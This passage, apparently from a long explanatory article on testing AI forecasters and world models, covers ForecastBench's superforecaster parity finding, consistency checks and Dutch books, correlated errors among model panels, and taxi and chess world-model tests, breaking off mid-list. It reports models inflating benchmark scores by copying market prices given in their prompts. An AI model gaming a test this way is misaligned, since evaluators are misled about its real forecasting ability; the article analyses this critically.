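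Testing old-text models also doesn't replace testing the models that people use. A good result for talkie would be some evidence of what this kind of training can do, but it would not show how accurately GPT-5.5 predicts next year's events.

### Could a model from 1911 discover general relativity?

Levine and colleagues hope to find out whether such models can arrive at discoveries made after their cutoffs. They cite Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

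The bending of starlight by the Sun makes a good test question. In 1911 Einstein calculated that light passing the Sun's edge should bend by 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). His finished theory, general relativity, gives about 1.75, and measurements during an eclipse in 1919 favoured the larger figure. A model that merely repeated the physics of 1911 would therefore predict about half the correct value. Mercury's orbit is a less demanding test. General relativity explains a drift of 43 arcseconds per century that Newton's theory does not, but astronomers had published that figure long before 1911, so the model would have encountered it in training and could have adjusted a theory to fit it.

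Levine and colleagues have so far tried a much more modest test. They gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few examples of Python, a programming language from 1991, and asked for new programs, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved a small share of the problems, and every correct program was either a single simple line or a slight change to an example. In the most interesting case, talkie was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues suggest later targets such as Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and the 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind photocopiers.

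A clean success on the 1911 test would be strong evidence against Silver and Sutton's view that a system trained on the beliefs of an era can only repeat them. But the model could get the theory from a single misdated textbook in its training data, or from the question itself. "Could gravity be a curvature of space and time?" contains the central idea, just as the question about the trash can in Detroit contained its answer. The tester could also use hindsight to pick, out of 10,000 theories the model produces, the one that matches Einstein's, which no physicist in 1911 could have done. To prevent this, the model would have to rank its theories before anyone looked at them.

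A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might be too small or the scans too poor. Training a second model of the same size on modern text would help. If that model can't follow the derivation even after training on modern textbooks, we can learn little from the 1911 model's failure about old text or about discovery.

General relativity is also an unusually favourable case, because Einstein reached it largely by reasoning from known results. Henri Becquerel, by contrast, discovered radioactivity by chance in 1896, when uranium salts darkened a wrapped photographic plate. A model trained on text up to 1895 would have had very little to reason from, and discovering radioactivity would still have required a physical experiment.

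### Waiting for the outcome

Testers can avoid most of these leaks by asking about events before they happen, but this takes longer. A backtest can cover ten years of events in an afternoon, and a developer can repeat it after every change. A test on future events may take months, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. Developers also can't repeat it exactly, because the web pages that the model searched will have changed.

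ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the best-known test of this kind. As Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, describe it, the organisers release a new set of questions every two weeks, and developers have 24 hours to submit forecasts. There are two types of question:

- Dataset questions come from templates applied to regularly updated statistics, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Each asks for forecasts at up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.
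- Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people have already put a probability on the event.

In July 2024 the organisers gave 200 of the questions to members of the public and to 39 superforecasters. The superforecasters scored 0.096, the public 0.121 and the best language model 0.122.

Even when a test waits for events to happen, a model may be able to score well in the meantime by agreeing with human forecasters. Until a market question resolves, ForecastBench scores forecasts against the human crowd's latest probability. This gives an early indication, but until the question resolves, a forecaster who disagrees with the crowd and turns out to be right scores worse than one who agrees with it.

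### The parity finding of July 2026

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for current information, combines forecasts from several language models, and has another model review their reasoning. On market questions it ranked above the superforecasters, which no named system had done before.

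The statistics support "likely parity" at most. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were 14% to 16%. These results don't establish a difference in accuracy, but they don't rule one out.

The comparison is also indirect, because the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and the models have answered different questions since then. To adjust for difficulty, ForecastBench subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due from each score on market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the public data, reports that the superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173 (a score of 0.0830 against 0.1003) and that Cassi's system beat it by 0.0220 on its own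 questions. These margins differ by less than 0.005, while the 95% interval around each is about 0.034 wide. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the models are being compared with superforecasters' forecasts from two years ago. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the result, but the Institute itself warns that the comparison grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment also argues that superforecasters do better in teams but worked largely alone in this exercise. The second claim is only partly right, because Karger and colleagues let them see one another's forecasts and discuss the questions for roughly the second half of the nine days.

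A further objection is that ForecastBench shows forecasters the price of each market question from ten days before the deadline, so a model can copy it. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and it submitted the exact price for 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus calculated how much seeing the market prices improves a model's score. ForecastBench now reports scores on a scale where always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. On market questions, the organisers' own test models typically scored 51.5 without the prices and 68.1 with them. They would have scored 70.9 by copying the price unchanged. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the due date. That comparison is slightly unfair, since the due-date price was ten days newer than the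 one the forecasters saw. But three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard also scored no better than they would have by copying the older price.

This weakens the case that most of these models forecast market questions well. It weakens the parity finding much less, because the superforecasters also saw the prices. They scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6, so both appear to have added information beyond the prices. Neither result remains statistically significant after correcting for the 527 entries tested, though Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because others had singled them out beforehand.

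Hiding the human forecasts is a cleaner solution. Metaculus does this in live tournaments where AI bots and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the top bots lost clearly, with a head-to-head score of −20.0, where 0 would mean equal performance. In spring 2026 the bot team scored −1.25 over 99 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for that summer, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 94% of the time between equal teams. These tournaments avoid both the old human baseline and the visible human forecasts, and they also suggest rough parity on questions that resolve within a few months.

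The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would replace the 2024 baseline but won't help with distant events. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that forecasting research concentrates on the short term because scientists don't want to wait fifty years for a result. The longest forecasts from ForecastBench's first round resolve in 2034.

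## Checking when no answer is known

Suppose a model gives the Millbrook bridge a 30% chance of closing to heavy trucks before 2030 and a 20% chance of closing before 2034. Nobody can score either forecast yet. But a bridge that closes before 2030 has also closed before 2034, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first. A tester can therefore tell today that at least one of the probabilities is wrong, but not which one.

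Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, built a general test on this idea. They wanted a way to find mistakes in models that know more than their examiners. Their condition is

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

where x₁, x₂ and so on are questions and f(x) is the model's answer to x. P is a relation between the questions that a person can confirm, and Q is a relation that the correct answers must have whenever P holds. For the bridge, P is "closing by the date in x₁ implies closing by the date in x₂", and Q is "the answer to x₁ is no higher than the answer to x₂". A single set of questions for which P holds and Q fails proves that the model has made a mistake somewhere.

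### Chess, forecasts and bail

Chess engines were a good first case because they play far better than any person. Leela Chess Zero rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a player has only one legal move, making it can't change who is winning, so the rating should stay the same. Across 400,000 positions, it changed by more than 0.25 in 0.05% of cases. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns shouldn't change the rating either, but it did by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases. A program that searched for bad cases found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling did. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% after Black played the move Leela had recommended.

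Fluri and colleagues also asked two OpenAI models for forecasts, scored each failure from 0 to 1, and counted those above 0.2 as strong. For an event and its negation, a failure is strong if the two probabilities add up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

| Check | What should hold | Strong failures, GPT-3.5 | Strong failures, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
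| Paraphrase | Rewording the question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | The predicted 100-metre world record never gets slower | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) equals P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

These models are long out of date, but the pattern is still instructive. GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor on the simple checks and only a little better on Bayes' rule. When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong failures on negation fell to 2.9%, but results on the other two probability checks did not improve.

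In the legal test, GPT-3.5 judged whether 1,560 real suspects should get bail, then judged them again with altered criminal records. For 78 suspects, the model denied bail on the real record but granted it on a worse one.

A check is only as sound as its rule. The negation rule follows from logic, while the bail rule is a principle nearly everyone accepts. The rule about running isn't quite true, because the official men's 100-metre record went from 9.83 back up to 9.92 seconds after athletics officials annulled Ben Johnson's 1987 run. The model also needs the same information for every question, since news can be a good reason to change a forecast.

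### The betting argument

The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti treated probabilities as prices for bets, which gives a way to measure how serious an inconsistency between them is. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a bridge will close this year and a 40% chance that it won't. At those prices, a ticket that pays $1 if the bridge closes costs $0.70, and a ticket that pays $1 if it stays open costs $0.40. Someone who sells the model both tickets collects $1.10 and pays out $1.00, because exactly one ticket wins, so the model loses $0.10 whether or not the bridge closes. If the two probabilities added up to only 90%, the other party would buy both tickets from the model instead, and the model would again lose $0.10.

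A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out two theorems, which together show that a Dutch book exists against any set of prices that breaks the rules of probability and, given some limits on the bets allowed, against no others. Probabilities that obey the rules are called coherent.

The argument also applies to conjunctions. Suppose the model gives a 20% chance that the ferry will stop running and a 25% chance that both the ferry will stop and the bridge will close. The bettor sells the model the combined ticket for $0.25 and buys the ferry ticket from it for $0.20. Whenever the combined ticket pays out, the ferry ticket does too and covers the payout, so the bettor keeps at least $0.05.

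For a conditional probability, the buyer of a ticket gets the price back if the condition isn't met. Suppose the model gives the bridge a 50% chance of closing, a 60% chance that the ferry will be overloaded if the bridge closes, and a 40% chance that both will happen. The last figure should be 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. The bettor sells the model a ticket on both events, buys six tenths of a ticket on the bridge closing, and buys one conditional ticket. The bettor's gains and losses are then:

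| Outcome | Sells "both" for $0.40 | Buys 0.6 of "bridge closes" for $0.30 | Buys "overloaded if bridge closes" for $0.60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge stays open | +0.40 | −0.30 | 0 (refund) | +0.10 |
| Bridge closes, ferry copes | +0.40 | +0.30 | −0.60 | +0.10 |
| Bridge closes, ferry overloaded | −0.60 | +0.30 | +0.40 | +0.10 |

A language model doesn't have to bet, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a bookmaker could reverse the bets and hand the incoherent party a certain win. The guaranteed loss is therefore better understood as a symptom of incoherence. The Brier score, which is based on squared errors, reveals the same fault without any betting. Suppose the model forecasts a 70% chance that the bridge closes and a 40% chance that it stays open. If the bridge closes, the squared errors are 0.09 and 0.16, or 0.25 in total. If it stays open, the total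 is 0.49 + 0.36 = 0.85. Changing the forecasts to 65% and 35% lowers the total to 0.245 if the bridge closes and 0.845 if it stays open. The incoherent pair is therefore less accurate than this coherent pair whether or not the bridge closes.

An incoherent probability can be reasonable when finding the coherent one takes a calculation you can't do. For example, 50% is a sensible probability that some very distant digit of pi is even if you can't calculate the digit. Strictly speaking, only 0% or 100% is coherent, because mathematics determines the answer.

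### Do more coherent models forecast better?

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether consistency predicts accuracy. They started with 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. GPT-4o then wrote related questions, such as the opposite of a question or a combination of two. Some combinations would have joined unrelated questions, such as SpaceX's value given Sri Lanka's rice harvest, so a model rated 2,000 combinations for relevance and the researchers kept the best 200 for each check. They also discarded sets of questions whose wording didn't have the intended logical relation. The forecasting models answered each question separately.

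The researchers measured inconsistency by the profit that a bettor could guarantee. At fixed prices a bettor could repeat the same bets forever, so their imaginary bookmaker adjusts the price as the bettor trades. For an event with probability p and a negation with probability q, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

This gives 0.011 for 70% and 40%. It gives 0.057 for 89% and 1%, whose sum also misses 100% by ten points. The measure penalizes the second pair more because a 1% chance is very different from an 11% chance.

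Models with larger guaranteed profits against them tended to have worse Brier scores. With all ten checks combined, the correlation was 0.62 on the questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on the news questions. The models' error rates on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, predicted Brier scores slightly less well (0.55 and 0.38). Correlations for individual checks varied widely, from 0.92 and 0.71 for conditional probabilities to 0.60 and −0.36 for negation. The negative figure means that on the news questions, models that failed the negation check more tended to forecast better. The 0.92 is the highest of 40 correlations (ten checks, two sets of questions and two measures of inconsistency), and with so few models in the comparison, luck probably contributed to it.

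A newer study, *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026), found a stronger link. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. In one case, the answers were 40.00% for a small fall, 38.33% for a small rise and 81.67% for one or the other, although the first two add up to 78.33%. A bettor can make a guaranteed profit from incoherent probabilities like these. With the total stake limited to $1, as in the study, that profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent set, measured by the largest change to any single probability. If a model gives 70% to an event and 40% to its opposite, the profit is $0.05, because the nearest coherent pair is 65% and 35%.

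The average profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' ranking by coherence closely matched their ranking by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, so a hundredfold difference in coherence came with a small difference in accuracy. Part of the correlation is arithmetic, because incoherence itself adds to the Brier score, as it did in the bridge example.

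How coherent a model's answers are depends heavily on how testers ask the questions. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a stock in one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's answers became almost perfectly coherent. When they asked each question in a separate prompt, adding an irrelevant remark, such as "my gut says the probability is around 70%", made the answers much less coherent. A tester who asks related questions together may therefore report far better coherence than users will get from single questions.

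Making forecasts consistent does not necessarily make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer related questions, then replaced its original forecast with one that fitted the others better. The new forecasts did better on the checks used to adjust them, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. The bridge example helps explain why. Moving from 70% and 40% to 65% and 35% always improves the total score, but if the bridge closes, the forecast that it would close is worse than before. A user usually asks only one of the two questions, so the guaranteed improvement for the pair may not apply to the answer they get.

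### Coherent and wrong

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of Paleka and colleagues' ten checks without knowing anything. For example, its probabilities for an event and its negation add up to 100%. It fails the other three because their arithmetic doesn't work when every probability is 50%. If one event has a 50% chance, for instance, and another has a 50% chance given the first, the chance of both should be 25%, not 50%.

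More checks would expose this forecaster, but a false story can pass any number of them if it is coherent. Suppose a model's answers all fit a history in which the county rebuilt the Millbrook bridge in concrete in 2020, when it is still the old steel one. The model gives a 1% chance that the bridge will close before 2030, a 99% chance that it won't, and a 2% chance that it will close before 2034. It could answer thousands more questions this consistently, and no set of bets would be certain to win against it. An engineer who had seen the rust could make money by betting that the bridge will close, but only by knowing something about the bridge. Andrews and Sarkar give a more extreme example, a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%.

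The link between consistency and accuracy could also disappear if developers trained models to pass the checks. Studies have found the link across models that differ in general ability, and more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Training for consistency alone could make a model's false story about the bridge more consistent.

### Repeated answers from one model

A tester can also ask a model the same question many times to see how often it gives the same answer, but this doesn't show whether the answer is correct. If the model gives a particular wrong answer 90% of the time, asking 50 times instead of five only gives a more precise estimate of that rate.

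Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. 53 people on a graduate course had collected them, sampling 50 answers to each question in each run. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. Its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 52% of all cases, so strong agreement was almost no evidence that an answer was right. Agreement was more informative when the smaller GPT-4.1-mini reasoned step by step. Its error rate was then 28% where agreement was strong, compared with 42% overall. These are 2025 models, and the rates will differ for newer ones.

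Agreement among a model's answers to a question is informative when its wrong answers vary. If no single wrong answer accounts for more than half of the wrong answers, then an answer that appears more than half the time must be right. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves a general version of this. But in its data, when a model's most common answer was wrong, that answer typically made up two thirds to three quarters of all the wrong ones. A tester who doesn't know the right answers can't tell which questions are like this.

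### Agreement between different models

Asking several models seems safer, since one model's quirks need not affect another. If two models are each right on 80% of yes/no questions and their errors are independent, both will be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%. When they agree, they will therefore be right 94% of the time (64 out of 68).

If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong 0.04 + 0.56 × 0.16 = 13% of the time and both are right 73% of the time. An answer they agree on is then right 85% of the time, not much better than the 80% from one model alone.

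The figure of 0.56 comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They measured it for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three models from different companies, on the task of choosing the better of two responses. To express what such a panel is worth, they use

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The three models count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent ones. A panel of ten judges, made from five smaller models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.21 and counted as about 3.5. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above 1/0.21, or about five.

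The effective number describes how precise the panel's average vote is, not how often the majority is right. The majority of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time. Adding three Gemini models and the five smaller models, each with one prompt, raised the effective number to 3.8 but lowered the majority's accuracy to 91.5%.

Hossain and colleagues don't identify why the strongest models share so many errors, but wrong labels in the test data may partly explain it. The three models were marked wrong on about 8% of the items. If 4% of the labels were wrong, all three models would be marked wrong on most of those items for answering correctly, and this alone would produce a correlation above 0.4. The researchers found that random label errors hardly changed the result for the ten weaker judges, but those judges were wrong so often that a few bad labels made little difference.

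*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. A model used to grade another model's answers will mark a mistake as correct if it makes the same mistake itself.

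### Where agreement works better

Wrong answers can vary more widely in mathematics. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, took one model's 12 solutions to each of 30 competition problems from 2024. The model's most common answer was correct for 11 problems. The answer favoured by a panel of models from four companies was correct for 17, the most possible, since none of the 12 solutions to the other 13 problems had the correct answer.

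Panels are less reliable where models share misconceptions. The panel unanimously gave the same wrong answer to none of the competition problems, 3% of the GPQA questions and 14% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. These are shares of all questions, so the error rate among unanimous answers is higher. On MMLU-Pro, the panel's preferred answer was right 46% of the time, so the panel was unanimously right on at most 46% of questions. At least 14 of every 60 unanimous answers, nearly a quarter, must have been wrong. The panel did poorly on this test overall, and a stronger one might do better.

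Shared errors also limit how much a tester gains by averaging forecasts. The squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error minus the variance of the forecasts. If one model gives an event an 80% chance, another gives it 40%, and the event happens, their squared errors average 0.20, while the average forecast of 60% has a squared error of 0.16. If both models give it 60%, averaging does not reduce the error.

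*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models on 568 questions, and concludes that the models are in effect a single oracle with noise. The models are less alike than this number suggests, because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. A forecaster who always says 50% and one who always says 20% would have errors with a correlation of 1, although they never agree.

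*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing the forecasts themselves. On 113 questions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar forecasts that dropping either from the best team of five forecasts lowered the team's score by less than 0.1 points, on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. Dropping Grok 4 lowered it by 1.7 points, although Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own. The study gives no margins of error, so the order of these contributions is more reliable than their size.

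Disagreement between models is easier to interpret than agreement, because at least one model must be wrong, however much their errors usually overlap. Testers can therefore look up disputed claims first, but they should also look up some of the claims on which the models agree. If a tester checks 200 random unanimous claims and finds 20 wrong, then about 10% of all the unanimous claims are wrong, plus or minus 4 points. The tester doesn't need to know how correlated the models' errors are to make this estimate, but it covers only the kinds of claim that someone can look up. The models may share more errors about claims that no one can check yet, such as what will happen to the bridge by 2034.

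## Testing whether right answers come from a coherent model

A model that predicts every turn of a taxi ride correctly may contain something equivalent to a street map, or it may rely on thousands of unconnected rules of thumb, such as "after three turns north, a turn east is usually legal". Both could score the same on held-out ordinary rides, but only the map would still work after an unexpected detour. Checking that the model's stated probabilities fit together doesn't show which one it has either, since a model can give consistent probabilities without a map.

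Researchers study this question mainly in small artificial worlds, such as board games, whose rules they know exactly. The state of such a world is everything about the present that affects what can happen next, such as where the pieces are. A history is a sequence of moves that leads to a state, and different histories can lead to the same state.

### A near-perfect score with no knowledge of the board

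*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example based on the game Connect Four. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns and may choose any column that isn't full. In this version nobody wins, and play continues until the board is full. The state is the number of discs in each column.

A model could ignore the moves so far and give each column a probability of one in seven. If the board has 1,000 rows, all seven columns have room on 99.3% of possible boards ((1,000/1,001)⁷), so every move on those boards is legal. A tester who checked only whether the next move was legal would conclude that the model had almost mastered the game, although it contains no information about the board.

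Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has the rules completely right if it accepts exactly the legal next moves after every possible history. The example shows that doing so after almost every history isn't enough, because the few remaining histories may be the only ones after which the rules forbid anything.

### Two tests that look further ahead

The remedy is to compare sequences of moves instead of single moves. This is based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem from the 1950s, which implies that for any two different states, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other, though that sequence may be long. Suppose column 1 holds 997 discs on board A and 998 on board B, and the other columns are half full on both. All seven moves are legal on each board, and so is every pair of moves. But column 1 has room for three more discs on board A and only two on board B, so dropping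 three discs there is legal only on board A.

Vafa and colleagues turn this into two tests:

- The compression test uses two histories that lead to the same state. Whatever can legally follow one can legally follow the other, so the model fails if it accepts a continuation after one history and rejects it after the other. Compression precision is, in effect, the share of cases in which the model treats the two histories alike.
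- The distinction test uses two histories that lead to different states. Distinction recall is the share of the truly separating continuations that the model also treats as separating. Distinction precision is the share of the continuations separating the histories in the model's outputs that truly separate the states.

The model that gives each column a one-in-seven chance accepts every continuation after every history. It therefore gets a perfect score on the compression test but a distinction recall of zero, so a tester needs both measures.

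A trained model gives every move at least a tiny probability, so the tester has to choose a minimum probability for counting a move as accepted. Vafa and colleagues used 1% in their main results. A move with a probability of 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after the other therefore counts as a difference, even though the model treats the two histories almost identically.

### Taxi rides in Manhattan

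Vafa and colleagues tried the tests on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets connecting them. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and wrote each ride as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. The first of their three training sets contained 2.9 million rides along the shortest route. The second contained 31 million rides along the shortest route after they randomly changed the length of each street to imitate traffic. The third contained 91 million random walks through the streets.

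The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on each set to predict the next direction. These models were trained only on directions. The researchers tried two sizes, with 89 million and 1.5 billion weights, and kept whichever did better on held-out rides. No start and destination pair appeared in both the training and test data.

The models did extremely well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of the turns they rated most likely were legal, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. The researchers also used a probe, a simple formula fitted to read a fact from the numbers inside a network as it runs. The probe found the taxi's current intersection in 91% of cases in the first model.

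The new tests gave different results. The researchers also tested each model with detours, sometimes replacing its chosen turn with a random legal one. They always left a valid route to the destination.

| Training rides | Location readable by probe | Compression precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% of turns are detours | Valid routes, 10% | Valid routes, 75% |
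|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with simulated traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The fall from 99% to 69% is worse than it looks, because most of those rides probably had no detour. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) reports a median distance of 32 turns between the starts and destinations in a similar test. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 28% of 32-turn rides would have at least one. If the test rides were about that long, the first model failed on nearly every ride that had a detour.

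The random-walk model did much better, but it also had about 39 times as many training tokens as the first model and 17 times as many weights. The traffic model had 1.5 billion weights too, and 14 times the first model's training data, yet it did no better than the first, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that random walks cover the kinds of position that a detour leads to, which taxis on the shortest route rarely reach.

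The same pattern appeared in models trained on the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games failed to treat most pairs of openings that led to the same board as equivalent, and its games broke down as soon as the researchers introduced detours. A model trained on artificial games did well on both tests and played almost perfectly despite detours. The two models had nearly the same scores on ordinary next-move prediction.

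### Did the best taxi model have a map after all?

Even the random-walk model failed the compression test half the time. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by its routes, it had impossible streets, some labelled north-west but running east and others passing over their neighbours. As a control, they took correct routes and added random errors at the model's error rate. The map from those routes was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the model's map was incoherent and that occasional errors could not explain the impossible streets.

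Beckmann and colleagues looked inside the same model and reached a different conclusion. They found a signal for almost every intersection. They then edited the signals to "teleport" the taxi to an intersection next to its destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the model's next turn led to the destination in at least one trial, so the model was using these signals to choose turns.

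The evidence for the streets is a little weaker. When the researchers inserted the signal for one intersection and then fed in a turn, the signal for the correct next intersection grew most in 76.6% of cases and was among the five that grew most in 93.3%.

In their account, the model has a good map but sometimes loses track of where the taxi is. The signals for thousands of intersections overlap in a small part of the network. Late in a long ride, if the taxi is still far from its goal, the signal for its true location weakens, and the signal for another intersection can briefly become stronger. The model then suggests a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's true location. Strengthening the correct signal cut the probability of illegal turns by 56% in one kind of failure and 75% in another. Since these errors came from confusing particular intersections, the control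 with random errors may have been a poor comparison.

This also changes what the compression score means. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of histories that ended at the same place, and 94 of the pairs failed the test. In every pair, the network's signals gave the correct shared location after both histories, and the failures happened later, during the continuation. When they kept the histories the same but moved the destination further away, compression precision fell from 0.983 to 0.167.

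The compression test therefore detects unreliable behaviour well, but it can't show whether the model's map is wrong or the model has lost track of its position on a good map. Developers need to know which, because the two faults need different repairs. This detailed analysis covers only the random-walk model. The models trained on shortest routes also scored far worse on the distinction test, so their maps may really be poor.

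### Searching for a game that breaks the model

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, criticise the probability threshold in the compression and distinction tests as arbitrary and propose a test that doesn't need one. They call a model sound if the move it chooses is legal after every legal history from which play can continue. One illegal move after such a history proves that a model isn't sound, but soundness can't be proved by any number of successful games. A sound model doesn't have to be able to produce every legal game, because learning from examples alone cannot guarantee both properties.

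Researchers trained 24 small chess models, each with 86 million weights, using six collections of games and four training methods. Three of the collections contained random games, and three contained games played by people or chess programs. On held-out games, the models trained on the largest collections chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. If errors were independent, a model with 99.98% accuracy would make an illegal move in about 1.5% of games in which it made 75 moves.

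To find illegal moves, Balogh and Jelasity had an opponent play White against the model. On each turn, the opponent calculates the model's probabilities for its reply to every legal move White could make. It then plays the move that leads the model to give the highest probability to any single illegal reply. Because the opponent plays only legal moves, any illegal move is the model's mistake. They ran this search from 1,000 openings for each model.

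None of the 24 models was sound. The model trained in the standard way on 10 million random games failed far more often against some opponents than others. It made an illegal move in 17% of games when White played the moves the model rated most likely, in 67% when White moved at random, and in 97% when White searched for moves that would lead the model to make an illegal one.

The models trained in the standard way on 16 million human games from Lichess seemed much more robust, and the search succeeded in fewer than 40% of games against them. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that these models stayed in familiar positions because they had learned to play sensible moves. When the researchers started games with 60 random legal moves, 30 for each side, the search's success rate against one of the models rose to 86%.

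Many models also became extremely unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the limit in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the models don't use an abstract board, since the rules of chess don't change after move 150. But these models were built like GPT-2, which learns a separate code for each position in a sequence. The codes beyond the limit had received no training, so even a model that tracked the board perfectly could fail there.

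The held-out score is still better evidence that a model rarely makes illegal moves in ordinary games, but the search tests whether it has learned the rules. The search also matters if a planner will use the model, because planners tend to run into the kind of mistakes the search finds.

### Readable is not the same as used

Balogh and Jelasity also fitted probes to their chess models. The probe classified each of the 64 squares as one of 13 options (six types of piece in two colours, or empty). If the model used the board state decoded by the probe to choose its moves, then making that board state wrong should produce illegal moves. They tested this with an opponent that picked the moves that most increased the probe's error. Against all 12 models trained on random games, this opponent caused fewer illegal moves than one that moved at random.

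For the model trained on 10 million random games, 86% of the illegal moves this opponent provoked were also illegal on the board the probe read out. The network contained enough information to reject those moves, but its choices apparently didn't depend on it. Training some models to output the board as well as the next move hardly improved their soundness. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models the readable board had no causal role in choosing moves.

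However, their probes read only the last layer of the network. In the taxi model, Beckmann and colleagues read the location best at layer 18 of 48 and moved the taxi by editing layer 11. The chess models might use a board representation in earlier layers and no longer need it by the last. To settle this, someone would have to edit the board in those earlier layers and see whether the moves change, because a probe alone shows only that information is present, not whether the model uses it.

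### Planets without gravity

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also explains, among other things, why objects fall. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model trained to predict orbits also learns the force that explains them.

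Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

They then used what they call an inductive-bias probe, which examines how a model learns new tasks instead of reading its internal numbers. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to fill gaps in the data in one way rather than another. The procedure is:

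1. Invent many small tasks in which the right answer depends only on the state. For orbits, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
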